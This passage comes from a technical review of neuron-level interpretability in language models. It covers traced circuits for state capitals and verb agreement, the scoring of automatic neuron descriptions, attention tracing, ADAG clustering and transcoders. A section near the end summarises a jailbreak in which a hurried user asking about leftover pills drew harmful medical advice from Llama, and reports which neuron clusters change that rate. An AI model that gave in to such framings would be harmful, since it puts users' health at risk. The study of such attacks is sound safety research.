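Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "State". When the Texas group was suppressed, the model named a different state's capital. This is good evidence that the Texas neurons influence which state's capital the model names, and that other units make it name a capital at all.

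The test is less informative about how much the model normally relies on each group. Arora and colleagues selected a separate $\alpha$ between −4 and 4 for each group, so a positive result means that at least one value of $\alpha$ changed the answer. The larger values may also push neurons to activations that never occur in normal use. Steering random groups of the same size with the same values of $\alpha$ would help show how specific the effects are.

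The only evidence for the "State" group is its neurons' attribution scores and descriptions. The model may not need these neurons, because "capital" and "Dallas" are enough to identify the answer without the word "state". Other neurons could also make up for changes to these ones.

A more demanding test of the chain would suppress the Texas neurons and activate the corresponding neurons for California. If the model uses the state to find the capital, it should then answer "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues made this kind of swap on the prompt "the opposite of small is". When they replaced the values that represented "antonym" with those for "synonym", Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "little" instead of "large".

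Arora and colleagues also steered a single neuron, L23/N8079, on all 50 questions. It had the highest attribution score of the four "say a capital" neurons. They varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. In most questions, scaling this neuron could flip the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

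This result is stronger than the group tests because it holds across most of a dataset and the factors only range from switching the neuron off to doubling it. Arora and colleagues take it as evidence that the model maps states to capitals internally. The neuron clearly helps to determine whether the model names a capital or a state. But the flip doesn't show that the model used Texas to find Austin, because a model that looked up "Texas" and "Austin" separately, each directly from "Dallas", could respond to this steering in the same way.

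### Ten neurons, one head and eight neurons

Subject-verb agreement is a simpler behaviour, and its circuit is easier to test. The model has to register whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the last position and choose the matching verb. Arora and colleagues found neurons in Llama that suggest this sequence. On phrases like "The secretaries near the cars", neurons for the noun's number appeared in the middle layers at "secretaries", and neurons for the verb's number appeared in very late layers at "cars".

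*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traced the sequence through Pythia-1B, an open model with 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads and 8,192 ungated neurons. The researchers used pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", which differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Their measure of the model's preference for the right verb form, equivalent to the logit difference, averaged 3.48, so the right form was typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one.

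The final circuit contains 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons are in layers 1 to 12 at the subject's position, and all ten respond to plural nouns. For example, neuron 5060 in layer 9 has an average activation of 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on words that aren't nouns. None of the ten responds specifically to singular nouns, so the circuit seems to treat singular as the default. Six of the ten distinguish plural from singular more strongly than any other neuron in their layer.

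Head 7 in layer 13 (L13 H7) carries the information to the last position, where the other eight neurons read it. Three of these, all in layer 14, support the correct verb. Neuron 1160 is active when the subject is plural and promotes "are", "were" and "have". Neuron 4146 is active when the subject is singular and promotes "is", "was" and "has". Neuron 6888 also supports singular verbs.

The remaining five neurons, in layers 14 and 15, reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. Mean-ablating all five increased the logit difference by 24.7 percent. They resemble the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

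In "The guards near the doctors", the ten subject neurons become active at "guards" and write to the residual stream there. Attention head L13 H7 copies the plural signal to "doctors", where neuron 1160 makes "are" more likely. When the subject is "guard" instead, the ten neurons stay close to zero, and neuron 4146 makes "is" more likely.

### Assigning neurons to a route

Pythia-1B has more than one head that carries number to the last position. To find out which head a neuron works through, Yao and colleagues used a form of path patching. For a neuron $n$ at the subject, they replaced its activation with the value from the other sentence of the pair and measured the effect, $S(n)$. They then repeated the swap while holding fixed what a head $h$ reads from the neuron's position. The part of the effect that disappears must run through that head:

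$$S(n \to h) = S(n) - S(n \text{ with } h \text{ held fixed})$$

Suppose swapping a neuron moves the output 6 percent of the way from one sentence's result to the other's. Holding L13 H7 fixed reduces the shift to 2 percent, so 4 percentage points pass through that head. Holding L15 H7 fixed instead reduces the shift to 5 percent, so 1 point passes through L15 H7. L13 H7 therefore accounts for 80 percent of the effect assigned to these two heads.

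For neurons at the last position, Yao and colleagues reversed the procedure. They swapped the head's output, repeated the swap while restoring one neuron to its original value, and attributed the lost effect to that neuron. They tested the 32 highest-scoring neurons at each of three positions (the subject, the preposition and the last word).

This is direct evidence for the links between neurons and heads, but it doesn't show how the ten subject neurons are connected to each other. A neuron in layer 1 may affect the head directly or by activating the plural neurons in later layers, and both would count as effects through L13 H7.

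### Testing the agreement circuit

Yao and colleagues scored the circuit with two measures. Let $G$ be the average logit difference on the original sentences. It falls to $G_{\text{ablated}}$ when they mean-ablate the circuit, and to $G_{\text{swapped}}$ when they give the circuit its activations from the other sentence. $G_{\text{other}}$ is the value when the model processes the other sentence normally, still measured in favour of the original verb. Then

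$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G - G_{\text{other}}}$$

Ablating the circuit reduced the difference from $G = 3.48$ to 0.76, which gives a necessity of 78 percent. Swapping the circuit's activations brought the difference to −2.29, so the model now scored the verb for the other sentence higher. Since $G_{\text{other}}$ is −3.48, the sufficiency is $5.77/6.96$, or 83 percent.

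For comparison, they ran the same tests on the circuit's whole scope, which is L13 H7 plus all neurons in layers 1 to 12 at the subject and in layers 14 and 15 at the last position. The scope contains 114,688 neurons, about 6,000 times as many as the circuit, but its necessity was only 83 percent and its sufficiency 88 percent. Nearly all of the scope's effect therefore depends on the 18 neurons and the head.

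The head L13 H7 alone has a necessity of 67 percent and a sufficiency of 68 percent, and adding the 18 neurons raises these scores by 11 and 15 points. These increases understate the neurons' importance, because the ten subject neurons act largely through the head. In a separate test of neurons at the subject position, intervening on the top 31 was enough to bring both scores to 50 percent without intervening on the head.

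Yao and colleagues chose sufficiency over faithfulness because faithfulness requires ablating everything outside the circuit, which is hard to define for a single component. In another test, they left the circuit unchanged and gave all the other neurons in the scope their activations from randomly chosen sentences. The logit difference stayed at 3.54 even when those sentences had a subject of the opposite grammatical number, so the other neurons in the scope contribute little information about number.

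The scope starts at layer 1 because mean-ablating the layer 0 MLP at the subject damaged the model's predictions too much. It raised the average loss on the right verb by 0.82, which corresponds to cutting the verb's probability by more than half. The same ablation in layer 5 had almost no effect. Yao and colleagues suggest that layer 0 may construct the representation of number and that their circuit only carries it forward. The circuit therefore doesn't explain how the model gets from the word "guards" to the first plural signal.

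### One number inside the head

The output of L13 H7 before its final matrix is a vector of 256 numbers. Yao and colleagues looked for a single direction within it that carries the number of the subject. They used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction $v$ so that swapping only the component along it changes the model's answer as much as possible. If $x$ is the head's vector on the original sentence and $x'$ its vector on the other one, the swap gives

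$$x + (x' \cdot v - x \cdot v)\,v$$

For example, if the component along $v$ is 2 for one sentence and −1 for the other, the swap changes 2 to −1 and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged.

Swapping this one component had a sufficiency of 71.5 percent, slightly more than the 68 percent for the whole head. Swapping the other 255 dimensions gave −3.3 percent, a weak effect in the opposite direction. The method trains $v$ to control the answer, so the 71.5 percent alone is weak evidence that the model normally uses this direction. The near-zero result for the other dimensions is stronger evidence because it rules out a second strong signal elsewhere in the head on these sentences.

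### Where the circuit works and where it fails

Yao and colleagues found the circuit on sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "near the doctors", and then tested it on other sentences. Sufficiency was 80 percent for sentences like "The guard that the doctor liked", 89 percent for those like "The guard that liked the doctor", and 78 percent for just "The guard" or "The guards". It was above 80 percent with new subjects or new verbs.

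The researchers collected 80 sentence beginnings from WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and wrote a counterpart for each by changing a singular subject to plural or a plural one to singular. For "The origins of Imagism are", the counterpart is "The origin of Imagism is". The circuit had a necessity of 73 percent and a sufficiency of 82 percent on these, close to its results on the artificial sentences. The test shows that the circuit doesn't depend on a small vocabulary. The test covers less variety in grammar than in vocabulary, since most of the examples again have a subject followed by a prepositional phrase.

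The circuit explained less of the model's behaviour when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The model strongly preferred the right verb, with a logit difference of 3.70. Swapping the circuit's activations lowered the difference only to 0.56, a sufficiency of 42 percent, so the model kept its original preference on average. Adding adjectives or an introductory phrase had no comparable effect. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight neurons at the last position work only when the preceding word ends a noun phrase. If so, the model must rely partly on other units to apply the same rule after an adverb.

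### Choices made by hand

Building the circuit required several judgment calls. Yao and colleagues used RelP to find candidates and added a few neurons that write towards the directions they had found for number. This gave 21 candidates, and they removed three that made little difference. They chose the single head themselves, although L15 H2 also carries some of the signal. They also left out neurons at the preposition, even though the signal L13 H7 reads there is about half as strong as at the subject.

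They therefore don't claim to have found the smallest, the best or the complete circuit. Their choice of neurons is less arbitrary than this procedure might make it seem, because all 18 rank among the top 35 by both RelP and integrated gradients. It is much less certain which other neurons and heads belong in the circuit.

### The circuit during training

The developers of Pythia published copies of the model from many stages of training, so Yao and colleagues could follow the circuit as it formed. Up to step 512, the model preferred singular verbs whatever the subject was. By step 2,000 of 143,000, it got both sentences right in 99.0 percent of pairs. At the end of training, it did so in 94.8 percent of pairs, and the logit difference was similar.

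The circuit changed a great deal while the behaviour stayed fairly stable. The second column of the table gives the number of top-ranked subject neurons needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50 percent, which Yao and colleagues estimated by testing neuron counts that were powers of two. The other columns give the smaller of the necessity and sufficiency scores for each head.

| Training step | Subject neurons needed | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
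|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The number of neurons fell sharply at first and then fluctuated. The smaller sets consisted mostly of neurons from the earlier, larger ones. For example, all 21 neurons at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them remained in the final set. As L13 H7 took over from L15 H7, the routing tests showed many of the same neurons acting through the new head. The final circuit therefore developed from the early one, but tracing at step 2,000 would have identified different heads and hundreds more neurons.

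The decline depends somewhat on the threshold. With a threshold of 70 percent instead of 50, the number of subject neurons in Pythia-1B rises again at the end of training. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the final model relying more on neurons at the last position.

They repeated the analysis on ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M, each with a different random seed. All ten learned agreement by step 2,000. In the eight runs without major disruptions, the number of subject neurons needed fell from 345–766 at that step to 6–58 at the end of training. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs, and none kept the same three leading heads. This drop in neurons is therefore common across runs, but the leading heads depend on the run and the stage of training.

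The two disrupted runs had sudden increases in training loss. In one, the model could still make verbs agree, but the 30 subject neurons it needed at the end of training included none of the 12 it needed at step 50,000. Two copies of a model can therefore score similarly on a grammar test while relying on entirely different neurons at the subject. Yao and colleagues don't know why the circuits shrink or why the heads change.

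### Facts across languages and repeats in proteins

Sun, Huang and colleagues applied similar methods to longer chains of facts in *Bridging the Language Gap* (2026). They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the capital of the country where the American actress Anna Faris is a citizen. The model answered "Washington" in English but "Toronto" in Italian. They traced the circuits with attribution patching and included the attention heads' queries and keys, which RelP leaves out. An important head attended to a group of neurons for America in English but to a group for Canada in Italian.

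When they amplified the America neurons on the Italian prompt, the answer changed to "Washington". This shows that the model can produce the right answer in Italian if those neurons are active enough, which supports their view that it has the fact but fails to retrieve it. Choosing the wrong country explains only part of the mistake, though, because the capital of Canada is Ottawa.

Sun and colleagues also tested the circuit on a larger scale. Ablating 50 of its neurons or 40 heads reduced accuracy almost to zero, while ablating random ones had little effect. When they instead ablated the rest of the model, restoring 500 circuit neurons brought accuracy back to over 60 percent. These results are good evidence that the selected units matter for the task, but not that each neuron represents what its label suggests.

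They then trained only the 40 most important heads on Japanese examples. Average accuracy across eight languages rose from 15.3 to 18.6 percent, which they take as support for their diagnosis. But training 100 heads from the bottom of the ranking raised it to 17.6 percent, so about two-thirds of the improvement didn't require identifying the most important heads.

Neuron circuits also exist in models that process proteins instead of text. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied ESM-3 and ESM-C, which predict hidden amino acids in a protein's sequence. Many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice, often with some amino acids replaced by similar ones. If one amino acid in such a segment is hidden, the models can usually predict it from the other copy.

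Pomerants and colleagues first found a circuit of attention heads and whole MLP layers that preserved at least 85 percent of ESM-3's performance on such imperfect repeats. They then kept only about 3 percent of the neurons in each of the circuit's MLP layers, which preserved nearly all of the circuit's performance. Early heads attend to positions at fixed distances, and early neurons respond to particular amino acids or to groups of similar ones. In the middle layers, induction heads attend to the matching position in the other repeated segment and copy the amino acid there. Late MLP neurons then adjust the final probabilities. Some neurons that are active inside repeated segments lower the score of the correct amino acid.

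The ablations show that a small share of the neurons is enough for this task. The evidence for the order of the steps is less direct, because it comes from average effects between groups of heads and whole MLP layers, not from tracing one neuron to the next. Pomerants and colleagues analysed only sequences that the models completed correctly, and the models did so for about 79 percent of the imperfect repeats. The two models' circuits are similar, but ESM-3 also uses neurons for amino acids that disrupt the spiral parts of a protein. The researchers found no such neurons in ESM-C, possibly because ESM-C, unlike ESM-3, wasn't trained on protein structure data.

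## Why explanations of single neurons do not add up to an explanation of the chain

A traced circuit consists of neurons, heads and the strengths of the links between them. Researchers then interpret it by describing each neuron in words and reading the chain as a series of steps, such as Dallas to Texas to Austin. These descriptions are approximate, and part of what a chain does isn't a property of any single neuron in it.

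### Writing and scoring descriptions

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual method for describing neurons automatically and applied it to the roughly 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 is given excerpts of text in which a neuron is active and writes a short explanation of the neuron. A second model, the simulator, uses only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 means perfect agreement up to scale and 0 means the explanation predicts nothing.

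The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, as OpenAI acknowledged when it published the work. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, gives an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. When the researchers searched that layer for directions that were easy to describe, each a mixture of many neurons, the average rose to 0.718. Searching for high scores was bound to raise the average, but the size of the gap suggests that the low scores were partly due to the neurons and not only to GPT-4's limited ability to describe them.

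The descriptions in the Dallas circuit came from a refined method that Choi and colleagues developed in 2024. According to Arora and colleagues, a language model wrote 20 descriptions of each neuron, and the method kept the one that let a specially trained simulator best predict the neuron's activations.

A description can be wrong and still produce a fairly high correlation between predicted and actual activity. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose "stop" occurs ten times in a text of 1,000 tokens, five of them after one of these two words. If the description is just "the word 'stop'", the simulator predicts activity at all ten places. Half of these predictions are wrong, yet the correlation is still 0.71.

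Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the GPT-2 XL descriptions more strictly. They read each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all the texts that mention a concept and on no others. Even among the 0.6 percent of neurons that GPT-4 rated as best explained, the precision was 0.64, so more than a third of the predicted activations did not occur. They also intervened on the neurons to test whether each one carried the described concept's influence on the output, and found little or no such influence, even for the most confident descriptions.

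The second result is less surprising because the method describes only what a neuron responds to. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might cause the next word to begin with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and the same description would fit both. A real case is the capital-city neuron L23/N8079 in Llama, whose automatic description is 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. A reader could not tell from this description that turning the neuron down makes the model name the state instead.

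People make mistakes with such labels too. Ameisen and colleagues first labelled the addition features described earlier by looking at examples of ordinary text. They thought the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5, because a 5 tended to follow in the examples. They had mistaken an intermediate step for the result. Addition is unusual in that researchers can check every case and find such errors.

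### How the errors compound

Small errors in single descriptions can add up to a large error over a chain. Imagine a chain with three links, and at each link a description that predicts the next activation with a correlation of 0.8, far above the average score for GPT-2 XL. If every link is linear and the errors are independent, the correlations multiply:

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.512$$

Someone who follows the descriptions along the whole chain would therefore predict the last neuron's activation with a correlation of about 0.51, which accounts for only 26 percent of its variation. After five links, the correlation would be 0.33.

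This calculation is idealised. Real neurons respond nonlinearly, so a small error may have no effect below a threshold, or may switch a neuron from inactive to active. Errors may also be related, since two descriptions that are too broad in the same way will fail on the same texts. A circuit usually has several neurons in parallel at each step, and their errors may partly cancel. The real figure could be higher or lower than 0.51, but a good score for each neuron does not guarantee a good explanation of the chain.

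### The same neuron on different prompts

A neuron's description is based mostly on the texts that activate it most strongly. On a given prompt, the neuron may be only moderately active, and for a different reason. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons are easier to interpret at higher activations, and that weak activations of learned features are often polysemantic.

In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one of the features grouped under the name responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". The label "Michael Jordan" makes sense for this feature on this prompt, but would be wrong in a business report. Similarly, the "Dallas" neuron in Llama responds mainly to Houston. A label chosen for one prompt makes the chain easier to read, but it can't be reused on another prompt without checking.

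A correct description of a feature can also leave out the property that matters for the behaviour. On the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts and spellings. Only the word's first letter matters for the answer "DAG", and none of the three descriptions would single that out.

Part of the difficulty is that a neuron may be active because of something much earlier in the text. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the passages that activated them most, and traced each activation back to the input tokens, excluding the marker that begins every text. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for the activation only in the first three layers. A neuron's effects can be just as distant. More than half of the time, the layer-0 neuron that contributed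 most to the next word was at an earlier position than the one where the model makes its prediction. An annotator who looks at a few highlighted words around the peak activation would miss these distant causes and effects.

### How active a neuron is

The label "Texas" describes what a neuron responds to, but not how strongly it responds. The usual score is a correlation, which ignores scale, so a label can score well without this information. If a neuron's real activations on three prompts are 2, 4 and 6 and the simulator predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is 1.

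The next neuron in the chain depends on the size of the activations. Suppose the virtual weight to it is 0.5, its other inputs add up to −3.5, and it uses a ReLU. The real activations contribute 1, 2 and 3, so the second neuron stays at zero on all three prompts. The predicted activations would contribute 2, 4 and 6, which would switch it on for two of them. A description with a perfect score would therefore give the wrong result at the next link.

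The effect of an intervention in a real model also depends on its size. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the feature for "say a word with A in this place" on the acronym prompt, the answer hardly changed, but it did change when they set the feature to −5 times its normal value. They note that their labels are typically much too coarse to match a feature's precise pattern of activation. On the addition task, for example, they struggled to tell apart features that represent a number's approximate size with different precision, though this difference determines how much each feature can contribute to the exact sum.

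### Contributions too small to name

A readable chain has perhaps 20 named neurons, and the rest of the circuit may matter more than those 20. The 0.5 percent threshold from the Dallas experiment would also exclude from the circuit 200 neurons that contributed 0.4 percent each, even though their scores would add up to 80 percent of the total.

How much this matters depends on the behaviour. On the agreement benchmark, some 200 neurons were nearly enough to reproduce the model's choice of verb. Attribution graphs of learned features, which aim to explain one output on one prompt, tend to have a long tail. Ameisen and colleagues show this for a second acronym prompt by discarding more and more of the least influential nodes:

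| Nodes kept | Share of inputs accounted for |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The second column shows how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues call this completeness, and higher is better, unlike with the completeness score for circuits described earlier. Cutting the graph from 55 nodes to 27 makes it much easier to read and lowers the score by 0.12. In their published diagrams, which are smaller still, they deliberately leave out parts that seem uninteresting but may be necessary, such as features that indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic. They don't measure how much of the behaviour these simplified diagrams would preserve.

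Removing groups of neurons one at a time doesn't show how they work together. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues zeroed 25 groups in turn on the Dallas question. The probability of "Austin" stayed between 94.1 and 98.4 percent for 22 of them. The model can do without any one of these 22 groups, but they could still be important together, especially if some can replace others.

### Why a head attended where it did

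Most tracing methods freeze attention patterns, so they miss the main step on some prompts. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Sally". The attribution graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that token. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) raises the same objection to feature circuits and proposes describing attention features by rules instead of collections of examples.

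Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to explain attention. A head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$, before the softmax, is the dot product of a query and a key. If we write the stream at each position as a sum of feature vectors times their activations, $x_i = \sum_m a_m u_m$ and $x_j = \sum_n b_n v_n$, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$(W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j) = \sum_m \sum_n a_m b_n \left(u_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_n\right)$$

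leaving aside bias terms and whatever the features fail to capture. The part in brackets is fixed by the weights. If it is 0.5 for some pair, and the two features have activations of 2 and 3, the pair adds 3 to the score. This makes the head's attention to position $j$ about 20 times as large relative to the other positions. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 such terms for one head and one pair of positions, so in practice one looks at the largest.

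Explaining a chain also requires knowing which heads carry each link. If two features are several layers apart, information can travel between them through many sequences of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, if information passes through one head or none at each layer, there are 371,293 possible routes across five layers, even without counting stops at different positions. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each link spans only one layer and its strength is a simple sum over heads. However, this makes links through MLP layers nonlinear, and they may hold only for the prompt being studied.

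In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that carried the name to the end attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for an aunt. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough, so they suspect self-repair.

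In another example, the model answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of a banana and then compares it with the stated colour. In both cases the later features received their input from rather similar features at "banana", but through different attention heads. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and another set when it doesn't. Changing the colour features in the queries of these heads from yellow to red changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. Even accurate descriptions of the units at "banana" would not have revealed this mechanism.

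The method explains the score for one position, but the attention pattern depends on the scores of all positions. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowers its score for another name, and finding such effects still requires manual inspection. Kamath and colleagues, who call the approach "somewhat brute force", showed that heads in a multiple-choice question attended to positions with a "correct answer" feature, but error terms obscured how the model had computed that feature.

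Other approaches do not require decomposing every score into feature pairs. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the few directions in the stream through which one token's position makes a head attend to it. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for exploring how a head behaves across many texts, as researchers already do for neurons.

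### Grouping neurons automatically

A circuit of several hundred neurons is readable only after someone sorts them into groups, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Ameisen and colleagues call these groups supernodes and form them by hand, based on whichever similarity matters for the claim. They tried some automatic methods, but none could produce all the groupings they needed. A different researcher might therefore draw a different chain from the same graph.

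Arora and colleagues built ADAG to automate this work. After tracing a circuit with RelP, ADAG computes two lists of numbers for every neuron on every prompt. The first gives the share of the neuron's activation that comes from each input token, and the second gives the neuron's contribution to each of the most likely next words. Together they form the neuron's attribution profile.

To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG measures how closely their input lists match ($A$) and how closely their output lists match ($C$), using cosine similarity. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two:

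$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2AC}{A + C}$$

This harmonic mean is high only if both values are high. Two neurons with $A = 0.9$ and $C = 0.1$ get a similarity of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. If two neurons push the output in opposite directions, $C$ is negative and the similarity is 0. ADAG averages these values over the prompts on which both neurons appear and applies spectral clustering, a standard method that divides a network into groups whose members are strongly linked.

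On the 50 questions about state capitals, the resulting clusters almost never mixed neurons with entirely opposite effects. With 16 clusters, this happened in 0.1 percent of pairs, compared with 14 to 20 percent for three standard clustering methods. But the clusters are not sharply separated. The silhouette score compares a neuron's fit to its own cluster with its fit to the nearest other cluster, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.07 for 16 clusters and 0.19 for 64. The boundaries are therefore partly arbitrary, and Arora and colleagues still choose the number of clusters by hand.

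Language models then describe each cluster's inputs and outputs separately, and simulators score the descriptions. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's for eight groups of neurons that people had put together. The language model's descriptions of inputs scored 0.774 on average, close to the expert's 0.779, and its descriptions of outputs scored 0.812, against the expert's 0.648. The comparison favoured the language model because it used the best of its 20 attempts for each group. But the results suggest that a group's effects, which the original method of Bills and colleagues ignored, can be described about as well as its causes.

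ADAG then processed the capitals dataset from start to finish, using 64 clusters. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Zeroing a cluster labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4 percent. Zeroing the same cluster had the corresponding effect on questions about California and Georgia, which is good evidence that it helps the model name capitals in general.

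Zeroing the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. Arora and colleagues consider this a match for the circuit they had found by hand. But that circuit had separate groups for Dallas and Texas, and the step from one to the other was the interesting part of the chain. Judging by its label, the new cluster combines the two, so it does not show that step. Zeroing the equivalent cluster for Los Angeles and California also had much less effect, leaving "Sacramento" at 89.1 percent.

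Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its training should prevent. The prompt's user is in a hurry, complains about "ridiculous" advice and has forgotten which of five leftover pills to take. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave harmful medical advice in 28 percent of its replies to the prompt. ADAG used 150 variants of the prompt to sort the neurons into 20 clusters. Arora and colleagues then set each cluster to zero or doubled it.

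| Cluster label | Neurons | Harmful replies at zero | Harmful replies when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first two clusters are a success because they are small, they strongly influence whether the advice is harmful, and nobody had to look for them by hand. But some of that influence may come from general damage to the model, because the share of incoherent replies rose from 5 to 21 percent when the first cluster was set to zero and to 13 percent when the second was doubled.

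The labels of the other two clusters would mislead a reader. Their labels imply that removing "medication safety deflection" should make harmful advice more common and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" should make it rarer. Instead, harmful advice disappeared in the first case and doubled in frequency in the second. This may be because ADAG derives the labels from contributions to the first word of the reply, while the experiment measured harm across the whole reply. Another cluster is called "urgent medication reminders" in the table of results and "medical pronouns" in the text, and its main role seems to be following instructions in general. ADAG makes grouping and labelling repeatable and much faster, but its labels need the same causal tests as labels written by people.

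### Features instead of neurons

Many researchers respond to these difficulties by replacing the neurons with units that should be easier to describe. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector $x$ from the model, such as the residual stream at some layer, and re-expresses it in two steps:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f$$

The entries of $f$ are the features, and $f$ has many more entries than $x$ has coordinates. Training rewards the autoencoder for keeping $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while using few features at a time. In the earlier example of three concepts sharing two neurons, an ideal autoencoder would have three features, one for each concept.

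A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer contains, but not how the layer computes it. A transcoder has nearly the same form, but it reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so its features can replace the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and writes to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. Their largest had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, only 88 features were active per token for the research model and 235 for Haiku.

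Replacing all the MLP layers with the features gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50 percent of cases. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. A replacement that disagrees with the original this often is a poor guide to it, so for each prompt Ameisen and colleagues add back the exact error at every layer and position and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation. This gives the local replacement model, which is the exact stand-in mentioned earlier.

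The attribution graph describes this local model. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the output logits, and each link's score is activation times virtual weight, as before. Because everything between two features is linear in the local model, a feature's incoming links add up exactly to its input. This avoids the problem with gated neurons, whose link scores can have the wrong sign.

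Cross-layer transcoders also produce shorter graphs. On a prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output had a length of 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. In the longer chain, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other across layers. If the original model does this too, the simpler graph misrepresents it by leaving out that reinforcement.

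### What the replacement leaves out

Reconstruction errors are the main drawback of using features. The largest transcoders had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each error enters the graph as a node that influences later features but has no inputs, so a chain traced back to one ends there. On one prompt that asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

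When features were ablated in the original model, the measured effect of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence given by the graph, over 20 prompts. This supports using the graphs to decide which links to examine. It is weaker evidence for the direct links, because with attention frozen, the intervention makes a direct effect on the next feature nearly certain. Comparing the graph's predictions with measured effects further along the chain is more informative.

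A broader test applied the same disturbances to the original model and the local replacement and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. This is direct evidence that a good match at each step need not give a good match over a long chain. These values should not be multiplied as in the earlier calculation, however, because that calculation used correlations rather than cosine similarities.

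Features don't always correspond to single concepts either. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model says "during", and features became narrower as the transcoder grew. Researchers then have to group the features again, by hand or with a method like ADAG. Describing features is also a larger task than describing neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that one public set of autoencoders for two Gemma models contains tens of millions of features.

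### The case for returning to neurons

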